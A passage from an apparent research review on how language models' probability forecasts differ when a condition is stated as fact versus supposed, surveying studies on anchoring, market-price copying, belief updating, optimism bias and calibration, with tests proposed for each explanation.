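| Model | Less likely, stated | Less likely, reported | More likely, stated | More likely, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
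| OLMo-2 7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |

A model that treats a report as possibly false should change its probability less than one that treats it as true, so the smaller changes are not necessarily errors. But a uniform discount would shrink increases and decreases by a similar proportion. OLMo-2 discounted only the sentences that made the statement more likely, while GPT-6.1 Sol mostly discounted those that made it less likely. Jhang noticed these patterns after seeing the results and didn't test them separately.

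Movement in the wrong direction is harder to explain. In all seven configurations Jhang compared, it was more common after a report than after a supposition. It rose from 7.9% of cases after a supposition to 12.5% after a report for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. Under Jeffrey's rule, mild doubt can shrink a movement but can't reverse it. To reverse it, the report would have to make the model less confident that the claim is true.

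That seems to have happened with an item about two college football players in a game. The added sentence said that the players were all 10 years old. When it was stated as fact, the probability that Gemma 4 26B gave to the statement fell from 80% to 0%. When it was attributed to "someone", the probability rose to 100%. Rejecting the claim makes sense, since 10-year-olds don't play college football, but it isn't obvious why adding it should raise the probability above 80%. Jhang suggests that people sometimes use "someone said" to signal that they don't quite believe a claim, and that models may have learned this.

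Some of the reversals are noise. The before and after probabilities came from separate conversations, and when Jhang asked three of the models the same question twice, their answers differed by 2.3 to 9.6 points on average. That variation affects both wordings, so it doesn't explain why reports produced more reversals.

None of these numbers estimates the framing gap, because somebody asserts the new information in both of Jhang's prompts. A supposition asserts nothing, so a model has no source to doubt. In the government example, the numbers correspond to the difference between 0.70 and the 0.47 that the model gives when a newspaper reports the fall. The dataset also gives only the direction in which a sentence should move the probability, so the experiment can't show whether a move of 26 points after a statement or 23 after a report is the right amount.

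Speakers can also present a claim in many ways besides these two wordings. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, sort expressions of belief into 17 types, including outright assertions, hedged remarks and presuppositions, where a speaker takes something for granted without saying it, as in "Now that the government has fallen". Each type could lead to a somewhat different probability.

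### Forecasts before and after news

A gap could also arise because a model reacts too weakly or too strongly to real news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. To find each news item, they took a comment that a forecaster had posted on the question, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the article most similar to it.

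Each model made one forecast dated to when the question opened and a second, with the news in the prompt, dated to when the news appeared. Yuan and colleagues compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. They didn't use the final outcome as the standard, because a forecaster who sensibly stays uncertain shouldn't lose points when an unlikely event happens.

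They conclude that the models changed their forecasts far too little. The models also often got the direction wrong. Their forecasts matched the community's in rising, falling or staying the same only 22% to 35% of the time, while picking one of the three at random would give 33%. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model agreed with the community 49% of the time. Giving the models all the news since the question opened, rather than only the latest item, made the two larger reasoning models worse.

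Part of this comes from how change was measured. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while any movement in the community's forecast counted as a change. If the community went from 60% to 61% and a model answered 6 both times, the model was marked wrong. Jhang also points out that the main results don't directly compare the size of the models' changes with the size of the community's. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, which makes them a poor guide to current ones.

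Still, the result shows that a framing gap could be the reverse of the one in the election experiment. If a model responds weakly to news, its factual answer would stay close to the 0.31 it gives with no condition. If it gave 0.45 when told of the fall and 0.55 when asked to suppose it, the gap would be −0.10.

Other researchers compare the changes in a model's probabilities with the changes that its own earlier probabilities imply. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) worked with the probabilities that models give to pieces of text. They took a model's probabilities for two categories and for a piece of evidence under each, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate the change that should follow the evidence. The actual changes matched the calculated ones more closely in larger models, with a correlation of 0.91 between the closeness of the match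 and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

That suggests gaps caused by poor updating should be smaller in larger models. However, these models had only been pretrained, and token probabilities may behave differently from written ones. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, by making a similar comparison with probabilities that models state when asked.

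In both designs, the researchers calculate what the model's answer should be after the evidence, but they never ask it to suppose anything. This tests whether the model updates correctly, but not whether its suppositional answer agrees with its factual one. In the government example, the calculation would test whether 0.70 fits the model's other probabilities, but it would not test the 0.55.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that probabilities models give in separate conversations often break the rules of probability when taken together, while stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. Some of the gap between fact and supposition measured in separate conversations may therefore come from an inconsistency that would show up between almost any two conversations, which is a reason to be careful with small gaps. The study also found that, in two test settings, models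 answering without written reasoning soon stopped updating their probabilities correctly as evidence accumulated.

### "Suppose", "if" and "assume"

The answer may also depend on how the prompt introduces a supposition. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* compared two ways of doing so, using 144 statements set in 12 everyday situations. One prompt says "Suppose Nicole sunbathes on the beach" and asks how probable it is that she will get sunburned. Another asks how probable the whole sentence "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned" is. A third asks how acceptable that sentence is. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2024.

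The models' judgments of the "if" sentences rose with their suppositional answers, but by less. When the two halves of a sentence were unrelated, an increase of 0.10 in the suppositional answer went with an increase of 0.02 to 0.07 in the judgment of the sentence, depending on the model. If the probability of an "if" sentence were the conditional probability, the first two prompts would get the same number.

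The larger Qwen model also rated "if" sentences about 0.30 higher when the first half supported the second than when the halves were unrelated, after allowing for the difference in conditional probability. People also prefer "if" sentences whose halves are connected, and do so more consistently than the models. In a framing experiment, the probability given to the sentence "If the government has fallen, the country will hold an election" might therefore partly reflect how connected the two events seem.

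Both prompts leave it open whether Nicole goes to the beach, so the experiment compares two suppositions and doesn't test learning. It does show that the probability a model gives under a supposition depends on how it is elicited. The models' token probabilities correlated at only 0.08 to 0.16 with the conditional probabilities they wrote down.

The word "assume" can have an effect that doesn't show in a model's first answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used a coin with an unknown bias to study how firmly models hold a probability. A model could be given a list of 64 tosses, only the number of heads and tails, a source's report of the probability of heads, or an instruction beginning "Assume that the probability of H for this coin is". They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the model's estimate moved.

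Suppose 48 of the 64 tosses were heads. Someone who starts with no idea of the coin's bias should give the next toss a probability of heads of (48 + 1)/(64 + 2) = 0.74. If only 4 of the 16 new tosses are heads, the probability should fall to (52 + 1)/(80 + 2) = 0.65. A model that treats the 64 old tosses as if they were only 16 would fall to about 0.50.

To measure this, the researchers varied the share of heads in the old and new tosses and estimated how much each affected the answer. The weight of the old evidence is

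weight = 16 × (effect of the old share of heads) / (effect of the new share of heads)

For a perfect forecaster, the effects are 64/82 and 16/82, which gives a weight of 64. The list of 64 tosses and the summary contain the same evidence, but nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave the list weights of 20 to 53 and the summary weights of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Written reasoning before answering brought the weights much closer to 64, with three models giving either form a weight of 58 to 67. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were near 64 for both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

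The models responded differently again when told to assume a probability. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, none of the six models tested this way changed an assumed probability after the new tosses, though five changed one that a source had reported. When asked how likely the next toss was to be heads, all six revised the reported probability and four revised the assumed one.

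An instruction to assume a probability differs from an instruction to suppose an event, so these results can't be used to predict the framing gap. They do show that answers that start out equal may diverge when new information arrives. A model could give an early election a probability of 0.55 under both framings and then be told that the president opposes it. If the model lowered its factual answer to 0.25 but its suppositional answer only to 0.45, a test that stopped after the first question would miss the difference.

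### Conditional forecasting questions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, earlier models did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who reported the result after talking to people at the institute, gives no figures.

The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, not a sudden jump when models grasp the idea of a condition. They wouldn't guess whether current models were better or worse than an average smart person at these questions, but thought the best superforecasters were still ahead. They expected a new benchmark to give a better measure within a few months.

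Zhao's students were also less accurate when supposing, but both groups of students answered the same questions, whereas the institute compared conditional questions with ordinary ones. A conditional question involves two events and the connection between them, so it may be harder under either framing. To find out whether supposing itself lowers accuracy, a researcher would have to ask the same question with the condition stated as fact.

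### How to run the missing experiment

Jhang's materials could be used to test supposition by adding only a third version of each prompt, with "Suppose that" in place of "Someone said that". With 120 pairs of sentences, the 95% intervals for the difference between the two existing wordings extended less than two points either side of the estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An 11-point gap like the one supposition produced among students in the election experiment would therefore be easy to detect.

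The analysis should count movement in the expected direction, as Jhang's does. If facts always shift a model's probability for A more than suppositions do, its framing gap is positive when B makes A more likely and negative when B makes A less likely, and the two could cancel in an average. The card experiments could show larger errors without a difference in the average answers for the same reason.

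The benchmark by Lee and colleagues uses simulated worlds, where the right probabilities can be known, and already includes the factual framing. Adding a version that asks models to suppose the same facts would measure the difference between the two answers and show which is closer to the truth. Image captions can't show which framing gives the better forecast, because nobody knows the right probabilities for them.

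The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, to study forecasts about causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. For a framing experiment, they would need to replay the game many times without interfering, keep the runs in which B happens, and count how often A follows. Forcing B to happen would instead give the probability of A under a counterfactual supposition.

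## Anchoring and other explanations of a gap

In the government example, the suppositional answer of 0.55 lies between the unconditional 0.31 and the factual 0.70, so the model may have started from 0.31 and adjusted too little. This would be anchoring, which can pull an estimate toward any number or belief that came before it. Other causes could produce the same two answers, but they would lead to different results when a researcher changes the prompts.

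### Starting from a number and stopping too soon

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people often estimate a quantity by starting from some value and adjusting it, usually too little. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

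People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward.

The 0.31 would be an anchor of this second sort, since neither prompt contains it. Suppose the model would answer 0.70 after a fall if nothing distorted its answer. To lower that to 0.55, the anchor has to move it 38% of the way to 0.31. If the effect is equally strong when the model supposes that the government survived, its answer of 0.15 there would be 0.05 without the anchor. The model should then answer 0.05 when a user reports the survival as fact. The framing gap would be 0.15 for a fall and −0.10 for a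 survival.

A coherence check won't detect this, because the suppositional answers of 0.55 and 0.15 average to 0.31 when weighted by the probability of a fall, and so do 0.70 and 0.05.

A better test changes the unconditional probability of an election, 0.31, while keeping the probability of an election after a fall about the same. The researcher could add to the background that a snowstorm kept several government members away from the confidence vote. That makes the government more likely to fall but gives little information about what happens afterward. If the probability of a fall rises to 0.80, the unconditional probability of an election rises to 0.57. If the model is anchoring, its suppositional answer should rise from 0.55 to 0.65, because its anchor has moved, while its factual answer stays at 0.70.

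The snowstorm also tests the opposite possibility, that 0.55 is right and the model overreacts to news. If so, the suppositional answer should stay where it is and the factual answer should fall to about 0.60, because less surprising news gives the model less to overreact to.

### Certainty and resistance to anchors

The model can start from 0.31 under both prompts, so anchoring causes a gap only if it is stronger under the supposition. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) suggests why it might be.

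Owusu and Feldman took 50 factual questions with numerical answers, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, and put an irrelevant sentence in front of each. The sentence before the Gandhi question was about a slot machine that had stopped on 64 or on 79. The models chose among nine candidate answers. Owusu and Feldman compared the probabilities of those answers with and without the added sentence, and measured the share of probability that had moved from some answers to others. They tested six small models from the Llama and Qwen families. Two were only pretrained, two were also trained to follow instructions, and two were trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

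The anchor shifted models' probabilities less when the models were more certain, meaning that they had put more probability on their top answer before seeing the slot machine. The share of probability that moved was 0.037 lower for each standard deviation of added certainty. Accuracy had no detectable effect once certainty was taken into account, so confident models shifted about as little when they were wrong as when they were right. The link with certainty was weak across the pretrained models taken together and much stronger in the other four.

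High anchors had more effect than low ones. In the two instruction-following models, a low anchor shifted the average answer toward itself only 50% to 64% of the time, which is not far from chance. Some of the effect measured there probably came from an odd sentence disturbing the answers.

A model may be less certain about the election when asked to suppose a fall than when told of one. If so, the same starting point should pull its answer further in the suppositional case. This is a guess, since the study covers facts and not forecasts. A researcher could check it by comparing how concentrated the model's token probabilities are under the two framings.

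### Numbers in the prompt

Knowledge seems to protect models from anchoring too. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B on familiar quantities and on invented ones, such as figures for made-up commodities. The usual index of anchoring divides the difference between the answers after a high and a low anchor by the difference between the anchors. The model scored zero on familiar quantities and 0.90 to 1.01 on invented ones. For comparison, the index would be 0.36 (20/55) for the wheel of fortune, and Bose uses 0.49 as the typical figure for people.

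Bose points out that following the anchor may be sensible when it is the only information available. One way to test this is to tell the model that the number is random. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 real quantities. The random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Qwen3-8B followed them almost completely, with an index of about 0.95. Jhang left GPT-6.1 Sol out of the formal anchoring tests because it had known too many of the answers in a trial run, so its resistance may come from knowing the answers.

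Nobody knows whether Keldovia will hold an election, so forecasting it is more like estimating the price of an invented commodity than estimating Gandhi's age. An incidental percentage in the background could therefore shift the forecast a lot. Because matched prompts contain the same numbers, the percentage would cause a gap only if it shifted one answer more than the other. A researcher can test for this by adding the same random number to both prompts and checking whether the gap changes.

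### Market prices

Models are more likely to anchor on a market price because it usually deserves some weight. ForecastBench takes half its questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the prompts for those questions include the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as reporting that several models "simply copy" these prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

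*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who repeated the price unchanged would score 70.93, on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 on the same questions without the price and 68.1 with it. The price accounts for nearly all of their apparent skill, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters came closest, along with Cassi, the AI system that the Forecasting Research Institute ranked above them on these questions. Other systems seem to improve on the market price. On an earlier set of market questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.075 for its system and 0.096 for the price alone.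 The best language model in the original ForecastBench study had scored 0.109 with the price in its prompt.

Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A model that reasoned well from the same news as the traders would also end up near the price.

Copying a price from the prompt is a worse strategy for conditional questions. Suppose that the prompt gives a market price of 0.31 for an early election. That price covers futures in which the government survives as well as those in which it falls, so it isn't the probability of an early election if the government falls. A model that copies it will give an answer that is far too low. The mistake is easier to avoid with the factual prompt, because the fall is news that the price doesn't reflect. Supplying a price could therefore widen the gap between the two answers. A researcher can test this by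 running both prompts with a price of 0.31, with a price of 0.50 and with no price.

### Historical patterns and extreme versions

An anchor can also be a belief about what usually happens. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes failed forecasts by agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. FutureSearch, which sells forecasting tools, selected and described these failures itself.

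In October 2025, an agent gave a 95% chance that the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again before the end of the year, because the Council had done so every two to three months in 2025. But the September package had been a comprehensive overhaul tied to an October deadline, and the Council made no further amendments that year. The agent had noted that the package might reduce the need for more action but still relied on the pattern. Another forecast gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001, but about 2.2 million voted.

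*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports a similar case from outside the company. Before the Bank of Korea raised its interest rate in July, models without search tools gave a 60% to 83% chance that it would leave the rate unchanged, as it had in a long run of earlier decisions. With search, the models found the committee's split vote and rising inflation, and none put that chance above 30%.

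Agents can also make bad forecasts by picturing the wrong event. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, again the company's own account, describes an Opus 4.6 agent that gave a 15% chance of any US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of 2025. The agent cited Venezuela's air defenses and the lack of an invasion force, among other reasons, but these were mostly grounds for doubting a major attack. The CIA then hit an empty dock with a drone. An agent also gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr, apparently because it was thinking of the bombed enrichment plants, but inspectors had been visiting undamaged sites since August. A third forecast gave a 3% chance of direct talks between Israel and Lebanon. The agent took this to mean formal peace negotiations, but a meeting of civilian representatives at a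 UN base was enough to count.

The company's paper, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how common such errors are. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts, out of 1,417 questions, and found significant reasoning errors in 24. Besides extreme versions and rigid base rates, they list a third error, in which the agent made a good forecast and then fell back to a more conservative one. This sounds much like anchoring on the 0.31.

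None of these cases compares a fact with a supposition. In the government example, a model might treat a supposed fall as one more case from Keldovia's history and a reported fall as a break with it. If most past governments fell without an early election, the model would then give an early election a lower probability when the fall is supposed. In both prompts, the researcher could add a reason why the history no longer applies, such as every party pledging to refuse a new coalition. A model that sticks to history only when supposing will raise its factual answer more than its suppositional one.

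The extreme-version error could raise or lower the probability here. A model that assumes a violent collapse might predict an election at once or none for a year. Stating in both prompts that the government lost the confidence vote by three votes would leave the model little room to assume different versions of the collapse.

### Doubt and fiction

Under Jeffrey's rule, doubt about the user's statement can only lower the factual answer, so it can't explain the 0.70. Such doubt may still be present and make another cause look weaker than it is.

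To measure it, a researcher can borrow a sentence from Li and colleagues, who told models in biased-coin experiments that independent checks had found a source's earlier reports accurate 95% or 55% of the time. If such a source reports the fall, and is equally reliable about falls and survivals, the model should give an election a probability of 0.52 in the 95% version and 0.33 in the 55% version. The suppositional answer should be the same in both versions, because a supposition doesn't depend on a source's report.

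A model that reads "The government has fallen" as fiction is doing something close to supposing it, which could remove the gap. But stories favor dramatic events, so a model that continues the plot might raise the probability of an election. The evidence that fiction changes forecasts is thin. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt asked for a narrative, even with the same news articles. Labeling both prompts as news, and then both as passages from a novel, would test whether fiction causes the gap. If it does, the gap should disappear whenever the labels match.

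Vividness seems unlikely to explain much of a gap, even if a stated fact is more vivid than a supposition. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote difficult decisions in several ways that kept the facts the same. In the three small models they examined most closely, more vivid wording changed the decision in 9% to 17% of cases, no more often than an ordinary paraphrase did. Wording that hinted at different values changed it in 36% to 47% of cases, about twice the rate for paraphrases. The models chose between two options, so the study could have missed small changes in probability.

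### A lean toward some answers

Training may also tilt a model's probabilities toward good or bad news. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether someone would pass an exam. In separate prompts, each model gave the probability of success and the probability of failure. Their score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores, −5.1 and −7.7.

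The name is misleading, because a positive score means only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. A model that gives 55% to both success and failure scores 10, while one that gives 90% to success and 10% to failure scores zero, even if the real chance of success is 50%. A positive score is therefore better evidence that models give too much probability to whichever event the question names than of optimism. Cho and Koshiyama also compare the average answer for each outcome with 50%, but that shows optimism only if fair answers would average 50%.

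Training after pretraining seems to determine the lean. All five Qwen chat models scored lower than their pretrained versions, and all four Llama chat models scored higher. The lean disappeared when the prompt stated the probability. It may also depend on the questions, since *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for political events and their opposites added up to almost exactly 100%.

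A constant lean raises the factual and suppositional answers equally, so it leaves no gap. If the lean is stronger under the factual framing, the researcher can detect it by asking for the probability that the country does *not* hold an election. The suppositional answer should be 0.45. If the news really raised the model's probability of an election, its factual answer will be 0.30, for a gap of −0.15. If the model leans toward the event in the question, its factual answer might be 0.60, for a gap of +0.15. To test for true optimism, the researcher needs pairs in which A is welcome and pairs in which it is not.

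Imannezhad and colleagues also describe a theory of human judgment that suggests another explanation. It holds that people estimate a probability from a small number of remembered or imagined cases, and that a built-in starting assumption pulls the estimate toward 0.5, more strongly when there are fewer cases. If supposing something brings fewer cases to mind than learning it does, answers should be closer to 0.5 when people suppose it than when they learn it.

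In the student election experiment, the control group's average was 0.51, so a pull toward 0.5 and a pull toward the unconditional answer would have looked the same. The government example separates them a little, because going from 0.70 to 0.55 means moving 75% of the way to 0.5 but only 38% of the way to 0.31. That makes anchoring on 0.31 the easier explanation. A cleaner test would use an event with an unconditional probability of, say, 0.80 and a factual answer of 0.65. Anchoring would put the suppositional answer above 0.65, and a pull toward 0.5 would put it below.

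### The form of the request

How a model is asked for a probability can change its answer by more than many framing effects would. In the experiment on stated and reported news, Jhang also had models give five weighted estimates and averaged them. When asked for one number as usual, OLMo-2 gave 42% of its answers at or below 5% or at or above 95%. With five estimates, that share fell to 5%. OLMo-2's average movement in response to news also fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8.

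The matched prompts contain the same request, so the form of that request can't create a gap by itself, but it can hide one. If OLMo-2 had a gap of 0.15 and the gap shrank in the same proportion as the movement, only about 0.05 would be left.

The ordinary request for a probability seems adequate for strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many different answers and used those beliefs to predict the models' other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred beliefs. It was a much worse predictor for weak models, so a gap in a weak model is worth checking with a second form of request.

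### Predictions and tests

Nobody appears to have tested any of these explanations on a framing gap in a language model. The student experiments are the only direct evidence in people, and they can't separate anchoring from a pull toward the middle. The evidence on random numbers, prices, base rates, extreme versions, fiction and the lean toward the named event comes from related tasks in models. So does the evidence on doubt and the form of the request, although Jhang's experiment did measure changes in probability after new information. Applying overreaction to news and the pull toward 0.5 to models is an inference.

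| Explanation | Prediction for the government example | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the probability with no condition | Suppositional answer too close to 0.31; the gap is negative when B makes A less likely | Make a fall more likely in the background; only the suppositional answer moves |
| Overreaction to news | Factual answer too far from 0.31; the gap has the same signs as under anchoring | Make a fall more likely in the background; only the factual answer moves |
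| Anchoring on a number in the prompt | A gap only if the number pulls one answer harder | Add a random number to both prompts and vary it |
| Copying a market price | Suppositional answer close to the price | Change the price or remove it |
| Sticking to a historical base rate | Suppositional answer close to the historical rate | Add a reason why the history no longer applies; the factual answer moves more |
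| Judging only an extreme version | A gap in either direction | Specify how the government fell in both prompts |
| Doubt about the source | Factual answer below 0.55 | Vary the source's record; only the factual answer moves |
| Reading the prompt as fiction | No gap, or a higher factual answer for a dramatic event | Label both prompts as news, then both as fiction |
| Lean toward the event in the question | A positive gap for "election" and for "no election" | Ask for the probability of no election |
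| Optimism or pessimism | The sign depends on whether an election is good news | Compare welcome and unwelcome events |
| Pull toward 0.5 | Suppositional answer too close to 0.5 | Use an event for which 0.5 and the unconditional answer lie on opposite sides of the factual answer |
| Form of the request | No gap by itself, but a larger or smaller one | Repeat both prompts with another answer format |

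More than one of these effects can occur at once, and they can cancel out. Suppose that anchoring lowers the suppositional answer from 0.70 to 0.55, and that the model assigns a probability of only 0.8 to the user's report of the fall. Its factual answer should then be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57. The gap is only 0.02, which could be mistaken for random variation, even though the suppositional answer is 0.15 too low.

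## What a gap says about the reliability of forecasts

If a model gives both 0.70 and 0.55 for the same election under different framings, the gap is direct evidence that at least one of the answers is wrong, but only under some conditions. It is not direct evidence that the model is a poor forecaster in general or that it has no stable belief about the election.

### Finding the wrong answer

A gap shows an error only if none of the legitimate reasons on the checklist explains it. If the factual prompt also gives the date of the fall, for instance, the model is answering two different questions, and both answers may be right. If no such reason applies, both answers are estimates of the same probability, and at least one of them is off by at least half the gap (0.075 here).

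The gap doesn't show which answer is right, if either is. The right probability could be 0.70, 0.55 or something in between, but it could also be 0.40, which would make both answers too high. The Princeton students were less accurate when they supposed something than when they learned it. That is a reason to trust the 0.55, the answer given under supposition, less than the 0.70, but nobody seems to have checked whether models show the same pattern.

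A researcher could use real outcomes to test which framing gives more accurate forecasts. They would collect cases in which a government fell after the model's knowledge cutoff, give the model both prompts with background information that stops at the fall, and count the cases in which an election followed. If the model gave 0.70 under one framing and 0.55 under the other in every case, about 80 cases would give a roughly four-in-five chance of telling a true rate of 0.70 from one of 0.55. In practice the model's answers would vary from case to case, so the researcher would compare the average Brier scores of the two framings.

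### Whether the model is a poor forecaster

On average, missing the right probability by some amount adds the square of that amount to the Brier score. If one of the two answers is exactly right, a gap of 0.15 adds an average of 0.15² = 0.0225 to the other's score. That's more than the 0.015 difference between the superforecasters and Polymarket on the Senate races.

A gap harms only forecasts on questions with a condition, so a model with a gap may still forecast car deliveries or interest rates very well. Paleka and colleagues found that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but they compared many questions per forecaster and never measured a framing gap. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that answered without written reasoning updated poorly, which markedly hurt their performance on tasks that depended on updating. A large average gap over a hundred pairs would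 therefore be a good reason to distrust how a model updates its forecasts on news, but a gap on one question about Keldovia would not.

### Why matching answers prove little

A model that answers 0.50 to every question has no framing gap but is useless as a forecaster. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan describe a similar problem in tests of logic, where a model that commits to neither a statement nor its negation passes a consistency check without reasoning. They propose measuring how far the model commits itself by adding the probabilities of the statement and its negation.

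Checking that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 wouldn't expose a model that always answers 0.50, since its answers would pass. A framing experiment can expose it with a prompt that supposes the condition is false. The model in the government example gives an election a probability of 0.55 if the government falls and 0.15 if it survives, so it is using the condition, whereas a model that answers 0.50 both times is ignoring it.

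Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. In their tests, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of zero, apparently because it got every question wrong and gave every answer a confidence of 0.

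Matta and colleagues built CoherenceBench to check whether a model's confidence in its answers follows the rules of probability. They measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. They asked it to write the probability that its answer was correct, read off the probability it gave the token "True" when it checked the answer, and ran each question 16 times to count how often it gave the same answer.

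One test used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Supplying the director's name makes the question easier, so it shouldn't lower the model's confidence. But confidence, measured from repeated answers, fell on 31% of the questions. Some of these drops may be chance, since each confidence estimate comes from at most 16 runs, and repeated answers may not accurately measure the model's confidence. For five other models, tested on smaller samples, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%.

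Written confidence seemed to do much better only because it was nearly always close to 1 and so changed little. When the model gave several different answers to a question, its written confidence in them should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by about 5 on average.

Matta and colleagues describe the usual measures as well calibrated on the surface but incoherent underneath. Their main experiment doesn't quite show that, because written confidence was also badly calibrated there, with an error of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is perfect. It's better evidence that scores can look coherent because they're stuck near certainty. For the same reason, a researcher learns almost nothing when a model answers 0.99 under both framings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) supports their broader point. It found that well-calibrated confidence measures often gave different results after a change in the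 prompt, or failed to change when the meaning of the answer did.

Agreement between the two answers may become even weaker evidence of reliability if developers train for it. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalized a model during training for probabilities that a bettor could exploit. This made it more coherent than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of questions it hadn't trained on. A developer could probably remove a framing gap in a similar way, but the matching answers might both be wrong.

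### Whether the number reflects a belief

A model's stated probability would mean little if it had no connection with anything else the model did, and there is some reason to worry that it doesn't. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff to Llama 3.3 70B. When a multiple-choice question asked how likely an employee named Sam was to have anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct answer, which was 11%. In a conversation based on the same statistics, it first named anxiety as Sam's most likely condition, then calculated that burnout was more likely, at 14.56% compared with 10.54% for anxiety.

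Newer models do better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests nine models on three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. The model judged how likely something was in three of them and made a decision in the other 13, such as whether to vote a player out or take a bet at given odds.

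The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with a single number, its degree of belief. They inferred this number from the model's probability answers to predict its decisions, and from its decisions to predict its probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

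Some prompts described the same decision in different ways, by stating a probability above which to act, the loss from each kind of mistake, or the terms of a bet. Weaker models acted at different levels of confidence depending on the description, and often required more confidence to place a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

So a capable model's probability usually reflects something stable, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. But it also depends partly on what has already been written in the conversation. In a further test, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and gave a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

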